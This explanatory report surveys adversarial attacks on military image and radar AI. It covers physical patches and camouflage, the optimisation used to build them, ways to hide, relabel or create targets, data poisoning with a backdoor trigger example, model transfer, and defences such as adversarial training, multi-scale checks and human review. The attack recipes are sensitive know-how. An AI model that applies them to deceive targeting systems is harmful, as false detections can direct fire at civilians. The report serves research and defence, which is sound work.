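*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some successful attacks exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than any real feature of the data. Retraining may well remove such a blind spot, but a brittle feature of the data is likely to come back in any model trained on similar pictures.

Engineers can also use adversarial training, in which each training picture is replaced with a version containing the small change that misleads the model most. This makes the model rely less on brittle features, but it takes a lot of computing power and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, because those features were useful.

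### Computing a pattern that survives the camera

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, describe an attack on a detector as training in reverse. Training changes the detector's weights to reduce its errors on a fixed set of pictures, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to produce the error the attacker wants. At each step, the software calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would bring the output closer to that error, then changes all the pixels slightly. The attack cut one detector's score on a standard accuracy measure from 83.4% to 0.3% without changing any pixel by more than about 3% of its range.

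They did this by editing image files. A deceiver in the field normally can't edit the deployer's images and has to put a marking in front of the camera, without knowing the exact angle, distance or light. The usual solution is to choose the pattern that works best on average over many simulated views:

minimise over δ: E[ L( f(x ⊕ t(δ)), y* ) ] + a·N(δ) + b·V(δ)

- δ is the pattern, and x is a picture of a scene without it.
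- t is a random change of viewpoint, distance and lighting, and x ⊕ t(δ) is the scene with the changed pattern pasted in.
- f is the model, y* is the output the deceiver wants, and the loss L is small when the model's output is close to y*.
- E is the average over many scenes and many random changes.
- N is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and V is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The numbers a and b set how much each penalty counts.

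The averaging matters a great deal. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues found that their early patterns failed as soon as the marked object moved to another part of the picture. They fixed this by placing and rotating the object at random during the calculation. The smoothness penalty V also made their patterns work from farther away, because fine speckle is the first detail a camera loses as distance grows.

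Both penalties reflect real physical limits. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than requested. They designed their patterns for a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre marking is about 36 pixels wide and detail smaller than a pixel blurs away. In simulated images, however, restricting a pattern to printable colours strengthened the attack against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

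### The turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle

The turtle that Danks mentioned is the standard worked example, though by now it is history. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, attacked an image classifier of that time, to which they had full access. They picked "rifle" at random as the label they wanted and solved this problem:

maximise over x′: E[ log P(rifle | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

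x is the turtle's original colouring and x′ is the altered one. The function t draws a turtle with a given colouring from a random angle, in random light and against a random background. P is the probability that the classifier gives to "rifle", d is the difference in colour as people perceive it, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Maximising log P means minimising a loss of −log P, so this is the general problem with a different penalty. The d term keeps the turtle looking like a turtle. There is no separate penalty for unprintable colours because the team included random printing errors in t, so only a pattern that still worked despite those errors could score well.

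The software drew the turtle in batches of 40 views, calculated how each part of the colouring affected the result, adjusted the colours and repeated the process. The team then made the turtle on a colour 3D printer and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 of the photographs "rifle", gave 16 some other wrong label and recognised a turtle in two. The classifier recognised an unaltered printed turtle every time. It mistook a baseball designed to pass for an espresso for one in 59 photographs out of 100.

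When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, it often output a related label, such as "revolver" or "holster". A targeting system might treat any of the three labels as a sign that a person carrying the turtle was armed.

The conditions favoured the attack because the classifier had to give each photograph one label from a fixed list, and the farthest simulated camera was only 20% farther away than the nearest. The method, averaging over random changes, is not guaranteed to work for views outside the simulated range. It has remained in use, however, and *DisPatch* (2025) describes it as a common way to make a detector report objects that are not there.

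### Hiding, relabelling and creating an object

A detector proposes many boxes in each picture. For each box, let C be the detector's confidence that the box contains an object, and p(tank) the probability that the object is a tank. The detector reports a tank if C × p(tank) is above a threshold in at least one box. The deceiver's aim determines which of these numbers the loss L must raise or lower.

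| Aim | What the optimisation does | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a tank | Lowers the highest value of C × p(tank) among all boxes | False negative |
| Relabel a bus as a tank | Keeps C high in the boxes on the bus and raises p(tank) there | False positive |
| Create a tank where there is none | Raises C in one box, then p(tank) in the same box | False positive |

To hide a tank, the pattern has to suppress every detection box around it, because even one remaining box would reveal it. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) hid cars from an overhead detector by lowering the highest objectness score (C), so that the detector would find no object of any kind.

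Creating an object needs only one successful box. Eykholt and colleagues computed a sticker that made a detector report stop signs on a bare wall. The software first raised C to 0.2 in one box and then raised the probability of "stop sign". Once that probability passed 50%, its product with C passed the detector's threshold of 0.1. Eykholt and colleagues found that creating signs was more sensitive than hiding them to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement, but they had spent much less effort on creating signs, so the comparison is not fair.

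Chow and colleagues used a cruder method, maximising the detector's ordinary training error until it filled the picture with false boxes. An operator who sees 50 tanks in a car park will probably distrust the display, so this method is better for disabling a detector than for misdirecting fire. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes another attack, which disguises the patch as a normal target object. Such a patch is similar to a painted decoy and might fool a person too.

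### Attacks with and without access to the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and all its weights, and can calculate the effect of each pixel directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's inputs and outputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also describes a grey-box attack, in which the attacker has some useful knowledge of the model, such as its structure or the kind of data it was trained on.

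One black-box method is to send the model many slightly different patterns and keep the changes that move its scores in the right direction. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack that uses only these scores, and reports that it suppressed detections in 77.5% of cases under the paper's own test protocol. An enemy can rarely test patterns on the other side's targeting software this way. The other method is to design the pattern on a substitute model and hope it also fools the real one.

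RAND concluded in 2022 that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because they require so much knowledge of the model. It added that cheaper and more effective tricks without any adversarial pattern are often available. That judgement still seems sensible when the deceiver knows nothing about the model, but it is weaker when a drone comes down in enemy territory with its model on board, or when the developers started from a public model. Woo and Lee, for example, attacked a public detector that had been further trained on overhead pictures of cars, and anyone who knew that would have the starting point for a grey-box attack.

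### Why a pattern made for one model can fool another

Researchers call this effect transfer. Brittle features partly explain it, since two models trained on similar pictures are likely to learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other types of network on their mislabelled pictures. The better a type of network learned from those pictures, the more often patterns computed for the original model also fooled ordinary models of that type.

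To control the cause more directly, Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of small models on the same kind of artificial data from different random starting points, then tried attacks designed for one model on the other. When the features in the data occurred independently, each model arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When a common cycle linked all the features, the models arranged them almost identically and 98% transferred. Features in real images are far from independent (wheels tend to appear with roads, for example), so some attacks should transfer between real models.

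Transfer between larger models is much harder to predict. Shrestha and colleagues used full access to two models to design a pattern for hiding vehicles, then tested it on other models with simulated aerial images. They subtracted the failures that an ordinary printed design of the same size caused. In a single run, the pattern caused failures in 12.7% of cases on the segmentation model it was designed for, 59.6% on a different segmentation model that they had not used to design it, and 1.7% on a larger version of the first. The rate was under 2% on all four detectors. A deceiver without access to the target model might therefore do better than one with access, but could not know this beforehand.

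### Poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker can also interfere before the model is finished. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) distinguishes evasion, which fools a finished model, from poisoning, which plants malicious examples in the training data so the model learns the wrong patterns.

A backdoor combines the two. Suppose a training set has 100,000 pictures and an attacker adds 500 of trucks with a small orange square on the roof, all labelled "tank". Training then minimises an average loss in which the clean pictures have about 99.5% of the weight and the poisoned ones about 0.5%. A large model can do well on both by learning to recognise tanks in the normal way and also to label anything with an orange square as a tank. If the deployer's test pictures contain no orange squares, the model will pass. The attacker can later paint the square, called the trigger,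 on a bus to make the model label it as a tank.

In this example, someone checking the labels could notice that some trucks are labelled as tanks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) also describes clean-label poisoning, in which the planted examples look legitimate. An attacker might add faint features of a tank to a picture of a truck that is correctly labelled "truck". The model may then learn to associate those features with trucks and later mislabel a real tank. This is plausible because the experiment with mislabelled photographs showed that models learn from alterations people can't see.

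The attacker's main difficulty is getting access to the training process. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), which is about software for detecting network intrusions, calls poisoning and backdoors a continuing risk but notes that they require this access and are less frequent in deployed systems. A model trained only on a military's own carefully guarded pictures is hard to poison, but using public datasets, outside contractors or images from the front gives an enemy more opportunities. If analysts mistakenly label dummy launchers as real, the next model will learn the mistake even without a break-in. Poisoning can also happen years before a shot is fired, possibly in peacetime, which complicates its legal treatment.

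### One flaw in a whole fleet

Copies of the same model give the same output for the same image, so a pattern that fools one drone will probably fool any other that sees it from a similar angle. Suppose that 100 drones each mislabel 5% of the strange objects they encounter. If their errors are independent, a typical object fools about five drones. If they all run the same model and have the same view, one object in 20 fools all 100 drones and the rest fool none. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second a deceiver can search for an object that fools one drone and use it against all of them.

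A backdoor spreads even more simply, because the same trigger works on every copy of the model. Using several different models should help, but only to the extent that attacks don't transfer between them, and models built from the same public model may share its flaws. One advantage of a shared model is that once engineers fix a flaw, they can send the same update to the whole fleet.

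## How well adversarial patterns work in physical tests

Most published success rates for adversarial patterns come from edited image files, and printed patterns usually work less well outdoors. Almost all the tests with vehicles seen from above have also measured how well patterns hide the vehicles from detection. Tricking a military into firing at the wrong object requires a false positive, where its AI identifies that object as a target.

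### RAND's classifier and its Jeep

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND, 2022) describes digital attacks on a small image classifier, followed by outdoor tests of printed patterns. The classifier labelled 73% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The researchers altered the photographs to mislead it, varying how much information the imagined attacker had.

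| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model and all its weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training data and structure | 10% |
| Its structure only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

The attack's success rate was only ten percentage points lower when the attacker knew nothing about the model. But the attacker could change every pixel of a photograph just 32 pixels wide, and the team presented the model as a demonstration, not as a stand-in for a military system.

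For the outdoor test, a drone flying at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) filmed a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property with dense foliage and open desert. The team fixed printed patterns to the Jeep and laid others along its route. It had full access to the three detectors it was attacking, and its patterns cut detection to nearly zero on all three in edited images.

The printed patterns had much less effect. In the team's published examples from about 100 feet, the patterns made two of the detectors report the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height the camera could no longer resolve the patterns, and the effect disappeared. One detector often labelled the Jeep a building even when there was no pattern on it.

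The 100-foot limit is specific to that camera and those patterns. A longer lens would raise it, because the effect depends on how many pixels the pattern fills. RAND estimated that a pattern meant for a distant surveillance aircraft would have to be at least as big as a football field, which is too big to put on a vehicle. But a small attack drone comes within 100 feet of everything it hits, so the limit is less reassuring for a weapon that chooses its target during the final approach.

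RAND also calculated that a pattern that hid a vehicle in 99% of video frames would still let the detector find it once every 3.3 seconds, since video has about 30 frames a second. That would be enough for good software to track the vehicle. The calculation spreads the pattern's failures evenly over time, but they probably cluster because neighbouring frames look much alike. Such infrequent detections are less useful to someone creating a false target. A pattern that works in 1% of frames also produces a detection every 3.3 seconds, but tracking software that waits for several detections in a row will discard it.

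### Printed patterns on real cars

Adversarial patterns worked better in a test in Australia. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put patterns on and around three cars. One design was a paper sheet of 119 by 84 centimetres on the roof, and the other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. The team filmed more than 7,000 frames of a side street and a car park, from heights of about 40 and 60 metres.

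Woo and Lee use two measures from that study to compare digital patterns with printed ones. Both measures are based on the objectness score, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object of any kind.

- The average objectness reduction rate is for edited images. It compares each car's score in the same picture before and after someone pastes in the pattern, and averages the percentage fall. A higher rate means a stronger attack.
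- The objectness score ratio is for printed patterns, because nobody can film exactly the same frame twice. It divides the average score in frames with the pattern by the average score in frames without it. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector's threshold is 0.5. A pattern with a ratio of 0.25 lowers the score to about 0.23, so the detector misses the car. A pattern with a ratio of 0.75 lowers it only to about 0.68, so the detector still finds the car.

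In Woo and Lee's edited images, the strips on the ground worked best, with a reduction of 85.5% against 72.6% for the roof sheet. In print, the roof sheet worked better. On the side street it gave ratios between 0.20 and 0.34, while the strips gave 0.43 on one car and 0.75 on another. Woo and Lee's explanation, which seems plausible, is that the sheet moves with the car and stays in view, whereas the strips work only if they lie in the right place relative to the car. A deceiver who chose a design from the digital results alone would have chosen the less effective one.

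Woo and Lee's printed results are the 2021 figures, which they cite, so the two papers provide only one physical test. The results also varied a lot. In the car park, the roof sheet gave a ratio of 0.21 on a blue car in the shade, 0.51 on a grey car in the sun and 0.75 on a white car in the sun. With one car in each condition, the test can't show whether the paint or the light made the difference.

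A larger weakness is that the physical test had no control, such as a sheet of the same size with a random pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, much of the damage came from covering the roof with any pattern at all. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds and labels objects correctly and falls when it makes false detections. Their detector scored 56.2 with no pattern, 20.0 with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0 with the computed one. In Du and colleagues' digital car-park test, a random pattern lowered objectness by 51%, twice the fall that the printed sheet produced on the white car.

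The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Both papers say that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the pattern didn't help. That is right by Woo and Lee's objectness measure, on which the roof pattern made with simulated weather achieved a reduction of only 54%. But that pattern was more effective at lowering the detector's precision score, which was 4.1, compared with 6.0 for the pattern made without weather. Precision is more relevant to a deceiver, who cares more about whether the detector finds the car than about its average confidence.

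### Die-cast models and a null result

In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, an ordinary printed design of the same size made one detector fail almost as often as the computed pattern, in 4.9% of cases compared with 5.3%.

In a physical test, researchers stuck a printed pattern on two die-cast model vehicles and took pairs of photographs, one with the pattern and one without, keeping the camera in the same position for each pair. At full scale, the camera distances were equivalent to a drone at 12 to 49 metres. Of the 24 pairs, 21 were within the range of heights the researchers had simulated, and the pattern failed in all 21.

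All 21 attempts in the physical test failed, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5% when p is 0.133, so the team gives 13.3% as an upper bound. In simulation, the rate for near-vertical views was 12.1%, which is below that bound. At that rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time, so the test can't show that printing made the pattern any worse.

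The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, so the attempts were not fully independent. If each position counts as one attempt, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 35%. The only success was in one of three pairs that the team excluded because they were closer than the simulated range. The researchers warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Their simulations help explain why patterns fail at a distance. Viewed from nearly overhead, the pattern succeeded against one segmentation model 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres and under 4% above 50 metres. RAND's Jeep patterns also stopped working at about 30 metres, but the cameras and models were different, so the close match may be a coincidence.

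A pattern also loses strength because it has to work in every scene. The team computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, and each one defeated the model in its own image. These patterns erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A single pattern computed for all vehicles and views erased only 6.5% of those pixels, even with no limit on its colours. When a research paper shows a small sticker wiping out a whole vehicle, the pattern may have been made for that one picture, and such patterns are no use in the field.

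### Camouflage over the whole vehicle

A deceiver can also cover the entire vehicle, so that part of the pattern is visible from any side. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) printed such camouflage as stickers for a 1:24-scale toy Audi and took about 1,200 photographs of each design they compared. Their design cut a detector's average precision from 91.3 to 28.4. It worked best in normal light, where average precision was 18.5, and worst in low light, where it was 36.4.

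A rival design in the same test was much less effective on the toy car than in simulation. It cut the detector's score from 52.5 to 11.2 in simulation, but only from 91.3 to 62.7 on the toy car. The photographs were also close-ups, taken from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to roughly 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car. The results therefore provide some evidence about a drone in its last second of flight, but little about surveillance.

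The camouflage was less effective against newer detectors. In simulation, it lowered the score of YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, from 52.5 to 2.3, but lowered the scores of two more recent foundation models, trained on far more varied data, only from 93.9 to 67.5 and from 89.9 to 74.2. Lou and colleagues had computed the pattern for YOLOv3, so part of the difference is due to the pattern transferring imperfectly to other models. Still, several of the physical tests described here used YOLOv3, and their results probably overstate the risk to a current model whose weights the deceiver does not have.

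Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, used an image generator to repaint vehicles in the style of their surroundings while lowering a detector's confidence. On aerial photographs of New Zealand, the detector's average precision fell from 98.3 to 18.3. Although the team had not designed the camouflage to fool general-purpose models that accept both pictures and text, those models' accuracy in telling whether a picture contained a vehicle fell from 96.3% to about 11%.

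Part of that effect must be ordinary camouflage, since a car painted like the surrounding grass is hard for anyone to find. In a physical test, the team projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a smartphone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped, but the main paper gives no success rate.

Adversarial camouflage for soldiers has not been physically tested. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes patterns that look like normal splinter camouflage and use a fixed set of military colours. One pattern cut a detector's average precision from 0.70 to 0.26 when it covered the clothes of computer-generated people. When patterns were pasted as patches onto people in real photographs, the best one lowered average precision only to 0.39, compared with 0.45 for a random pattern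 in the same colours. Changing the colours largely removed the effect, so a faded or muddy uniform may lose its protection.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from the echoes an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, but untrained people find the images hard to read, so armed forces have good reason to use AI to interpret them.

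The RAND team tested whether corner reflectors could hide vehicles from a radar detector. A corner reflector is three metal plates at right angles, which send a radar pulse straight back to its source. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. The researchers simulated its reflection and added it to existing radar images of ten types of military vehicle. With a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, the detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect.

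The researchers then retrained the detector on images with reflectors, and it recovered to 56%. They judged reflectors a poor way to hide because retraining defeats them and a bright spot attracts attention. That attention would help a deceiver who wants to draw fire, but RAND did not test that use.

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, attacked a ship detector by darkening parts of the image. The detector's score fell from 97.9 to 37.2, and the share of ships it missed rose from 4% to 41%. It also detected more ships that weren't there, with these false positives rising from about one in every 23 images to about one per image.

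Despite the title, this was a digital test. To reproduce it physically, a jammer would have to send a signal that, once the radar had processed it, darkened the right pixels by the right amount. The false ships were also a by-product and appeared at unpredictable points in the image, so they would be of little use to a deceiver who wants a missile to hit a particular ferry.

### Physical tests of false positives

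RAND named false positives as one of the enemy's two options but left them to future work because of limited time and resources and its sponsor's preferences. Woo and Lee, Shrestha and colleagues, and the camouflage teams also tested only ways to hide objects from detection. The evidence on making AI detect objects that aren't there, or mislabel real ones, comes from other studies, mostly on cars.

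The most direct physical test is APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs published in 2020 by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE's researchers computed patterns to make a detector report a chosen everyday object, printed them, put them up in public places and photographed them from various distances and angles. Some patterns worked, occasionally even on a detector they weren't made for, but most photographs did not produce the chosen false detection. In a later test on 138 of the photographs, a detector with no defence against such patterns reported the chosen object in about 8%.

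A rate of 8% per photograph is low, but a circling drone takes many photographs of the same object. Whether that helps the deceiver depends on how long the false detection lasts.

Making software mislabel an object has worked better, at least with road signs. In 2018 Eykholt's team put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the frames they tested. The team had already cropped the frames to the sign, so the software did not have to find it, and the only possible labels were types of road sign. Getting an overhead detector to label a bus as a missile launcher is a much bigger change.

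Researchers have also produced false positives in production cars. In 2020 the security company McAfee used black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate. In the same year Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University projected a picture of a person onto the road, and a Tesla slowed down for it. They also got a Tesla to react to a stop sign that appeared on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second.

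The taped sign and the projected pedestrian were closer to decoys than to adversarial patterns, because a person could also have misread the sign or been startled by the pedestrian. But they show that a false detection can pass through a whole commercial system and cause a physical action. None of the aerial tests showed this, because they stopped at the detector's output.

Lasers can make lidar, a sensor that measures distance with pulses of light, detect objects that aren't there. In 2019 Yulong Cao and colleagues reported making a driving system's detector report a nonexistent vehicle in about 75% of attempts, using false lidar points based on what their laser equipment could produce. Takami Sato and colleagues later tested nine lidars and found it much harder to inject a chosen shape into newer models, some of which vary the timing of their pulses. Few publicly described targeting systems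 rely on lidar, so these results matter less for armed forces than the camera tests.

Road tests favour the attacker. A car passes within a few metres of a sign, signs are flat and have standard designs, and researchers can buy the car and keep trying until something works. A deceiver facing a military detector normally has none of these advantages, although a captured drone would allow repeated testing.

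Even with cars, an attack's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on another. In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign recognition in several commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on one system, but the overall success rate was much lower than the original papers suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars keep a sign in memory once the software has recognised it. This makes hiding a sign harder, because a single correct detection defeats the attack. It should also make it easier to fool the car with a false sign, since the software would store that detection too. Military targeting software that keeps old detections on a map could have the same weakness.

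There seems to be no public test in which a printed pattern made an overhead detector report a tank or label a civilian vehicle as one, though armed forces may have run such tests in secret. The public evidence suggests that a pattern that hides a vehicle at close range is a realistic threat, while a pattern that reliably makes a bus register as a target from the air remains possible but undemonstrated. An inflatable tank produces false detections more dependably, but it can't make a real bus the target.

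### Defences built into the model

The simplest defence is to retrain the model on examples of the pattern, as RAND did with its simulated reflectors. RAND expected a software update to take hours and training personnel to take weeks, but it expected noticing the deception to depend partly on luck. A retrained model can still be fooled by patterns its examples didn't cover, and the deceiver can compute a new pattern against the new model or a substitute for it.

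RAND tried two other defences on its small classifier, and both had serious drawbacks. One was to train several models on separate parts of the data and keep spares in case an enemy stole the first. Each model had less data to learn from, and under a black-box attack the three weaker models scored 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The other was to shuffle the pixels in a secret order before the model received them. This made attacks much less effective but cut ordinary accuracy by 20%.

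RAND's more practical suggestion was to run detectors at several image scales and compare the results, since a pattern that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. To filter out false positives, the deployer would have to require detections at different scales to agree. Accepting a detection at any single scale would help find hidden vehicles but would also let through more false detections.

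Adversarial training has improved steadily on small photographs. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy at sorting photographs into ten classes when an attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74%, with about 94% on unaltered photographs. However, a model can resist faint changes across a whole picture without resisting a bold pattern on a roof, and vice versa.

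Other defences look for the pattern itself and cover or fill in any suspicious area before the detector runs. Woo and Lee suggest looking for abnormal patterns on vehicle surfaces and for scores that change strangely between video frames. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that smooth patterns in printable colours will be harder to find than the noisy ones researchers usually test such defences on, but they did not check.

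A few methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Chong Xiang and colleagues cover different parts of a picture, so that at least one version hides the pattern completely, and compare the labels that the versions receive. In 2022 their method guaranteed the right label for 62% of the pictures in a standard test, as long as the pattern filled no more than 2% of the picture. For detectors, a similar method from the same group pools the objects found in all the versions, so it recovers a hidden vehicle that reappears in any of them. It offers no such protection against false objects, because pooling keeps any object that a pattern creates.

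A defence can look strong until somebody designs an attack for it. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) cite an early result in which defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later defeated that technique every time. In 2020 Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others showed how to get round 13 more published defences. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism can deal with every attack, and note that earlier surveys covered object detection much less than classification.

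The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for much of the American work on this problem through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, which began in 2019. The programme's best-known public products are tools for testing defences. One of them, Armory, runs attacks and defences under the same conditions. It counts false detections separately from missed objects, so testers can see when a defence with a good overall score stops attacks from hiding objects but still lets in false targets.

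GARD also funded a defence by Jiang Liu and colleagues, who trained a model to outline adversarial patches and remove them from the picture. In a physical test on the 138 APRICOT photographs, it cut the rate of successful false detections from about 8% (11 photographs) to about 2% (three). The result is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and it does not show whether the defence works against a pattern that looks like ordinary paint or camouflage.

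A newer DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to move this testing into the field. It is building a team to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones under realistic conditions, using methods including physical patterns, poisoned data and electronic warfare. DARPA does not appear to have published any success rates from SABER, and it may not do so, since an enemy would learn from them which patterns work.

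## How a false detection becomes a shot

A detector's mistake is harmless until a person or an automated system acts on it. Before that happens, the false detection normally has to persist from frame to frame, score above the confidence threshold, agree with other sensors and be approved by a person, who often has little time to decide. These checks remove most random errors but are weaker against an object built to pass them. American crews have also shot down friendly aircraft after false identifications that no enemy is known to have caused.

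### Repeated detection over time

Tracking software usually waits for several detections before it treats an object as real. As an illustration, suppose a rule requires at least 20 detections in 30 frames, which is about one second of video. If the detector reports a launcher in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chance of meeting the rule is

P = Σ C(30, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 20 to k = 30

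where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 30. For a shed that the detector mistakes for a missile launcher in 1% of frames, P is about 3 in 10³³, so it practically never happens. For a lure that the detector reports in 80% of frames, P is about 97%. The lure produces 24 detections on average, so it can have a bad second and still pass.

A detector that is wrong about one frame will probably be wrong about the next, so real frames are not independent. The table keeps the average rates at 1% and 80% but changes how the frames depend on one another.

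| Relation between the 30 frames | Shed passes | Lure passes |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3 in 10³³ | 97% |
| Three independent groups of ten, with the same result throughout each group | 0.03% | 90% |
| The same result in all 30 | 1% | 80% |

Correlation makes the lure slightly less likely to pass as a launcher and the shed much more likely. At a rate of 0.03% per second, a camera watching the shed would produce about one false launcher an hour, since an hour contains 3,600 seconds.

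Correlation between frames also helps a deceiver whose pattern seldom works. The printed patterns in the APRICOT photographs produced the chosen false detection about 8% of the time. If frames were independent, such a pattern would almost never meet the 20-in-30 rule. But if the pattern works only from one direction, a drone that flies along that line for a second may record 30 false detections in a row. Testers therefore need to report how long false detections last as well as how often they occur.

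The deployer can make the detections more independent by waiting for the drone to move between them. Twenty detections from different sides of an object are much better evidence than twenty within one second. But this takes time, and it doesn't expose an inflatable launcher that looks real from every side.

### Real launchers among decoys

In another illustration, a drone force surveys 10,000 objects, 10 of which are real launchers. The detector finds 90% of the launchers and mislabels 0.1% of the harmless objects as launchers, which gives 9 true alarms and about 10 false ones. The deceiver then adds 40 decoys, and the detector mislabels 80% of them too, which adds 32 false alarms.

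A person then reviews every alarm. Suppose that person approves all nine real launchers and rejects 90% of the ordinary false alarms, such as sheds and lorries, but only half of the decoys.

| | Real launchers | Ordinary errors | Decoys | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, no decoys | 9 | 10 | 0 | 47% |
| After human check, no decoys | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Detector, 40 decoys | 9 | 10 | 32 | 18% |
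| After human check, 40 decoys | 9 | 1 | 16 | 35% |

The human check is useful in both cases. With decoys present, it cuts false alarms from 42 to 17 and roughly doubles the share of alarms that are real. Ordinary errors made up about a quarter of the false alarms before the check, but only one of the 17 that remain is an ordinary error, and the enemy caused the other 16. A commander who had judged the reviewers by tests without decoys would expect nine in ten strikes to hit a launcher, but with decoys only about one in three would.

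Stricter reviewing does not help much. If the reviewer rejected three-quarters of the decoys but also rejected three of the nine real launchers, the list would contain six launchers, eight decoys and one ordinary error. 40% of the strikes would then hit a launcher.

Raising the detector's confidence threshold has the same limitation. It removes sheds, which tend to score lower than launchers. But if the decoys score as high as the launchers, a threshold that excludes half of the decoys also excludes half of the launchers, so the ratio between them stays the same.

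### Sensor fusion

Fusion software often combines sensor reports by multiplying odds. In the same example, the odds that a randomly chosen object is a launcher are about 1 to 1,000. The detector flags 90% of launchers and 0.1% of harmless objects, so one report multiplies the odds by 900, to about 0.9 to 1, or a 47% probability. If a second sensor has the same error rates and errs independently, its report multiplies the odds by 900 again, to about 811 to 1, and the display shows 99.9%.

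That figure is right only if there are no decoys. Suppose the 40 decoys also fool the second sensor 80% of the time. About 8 launchers and 26 decoys then pass both sensors, so an object on the list has about a 24% chance of being a launcher. The software still shows 99.9%, because its error rates are based on sheds and lorries.

Suppose instead that the second sensor is a thermal camera, which reports only 5% of the decoys because they are unheated. About 8 launchers and fewer than 2 decoys then remain on the list, so 83% of it is real. The benefit therefore depends much more on whether the second sensor measures something the deceiver has not copied than on the number of sensors.

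The software also has to work out which reports from different sensors belong to the same object. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that American air defences were a long way from doing this reliably. They lacked the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors. A second radar may correctly identify an aircraft as friendly, but that doesn't help a missile crew if the radar's track never reaches them or the software matches it to the wrong object.

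### Human approval and over-reliance

Whether a false detection becomes a shot depends largely on what the system does if its operator does nothing. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley describes two modes of the American Patriot air defence system (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a false detection can lead to a shot if the operator is distracted.

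Even an operator who has to press the button may accept the label on the screen without question. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls this automation bias, an over-reliance on automation that leads people to monitor it poorly and follow its recommendations without thinking. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

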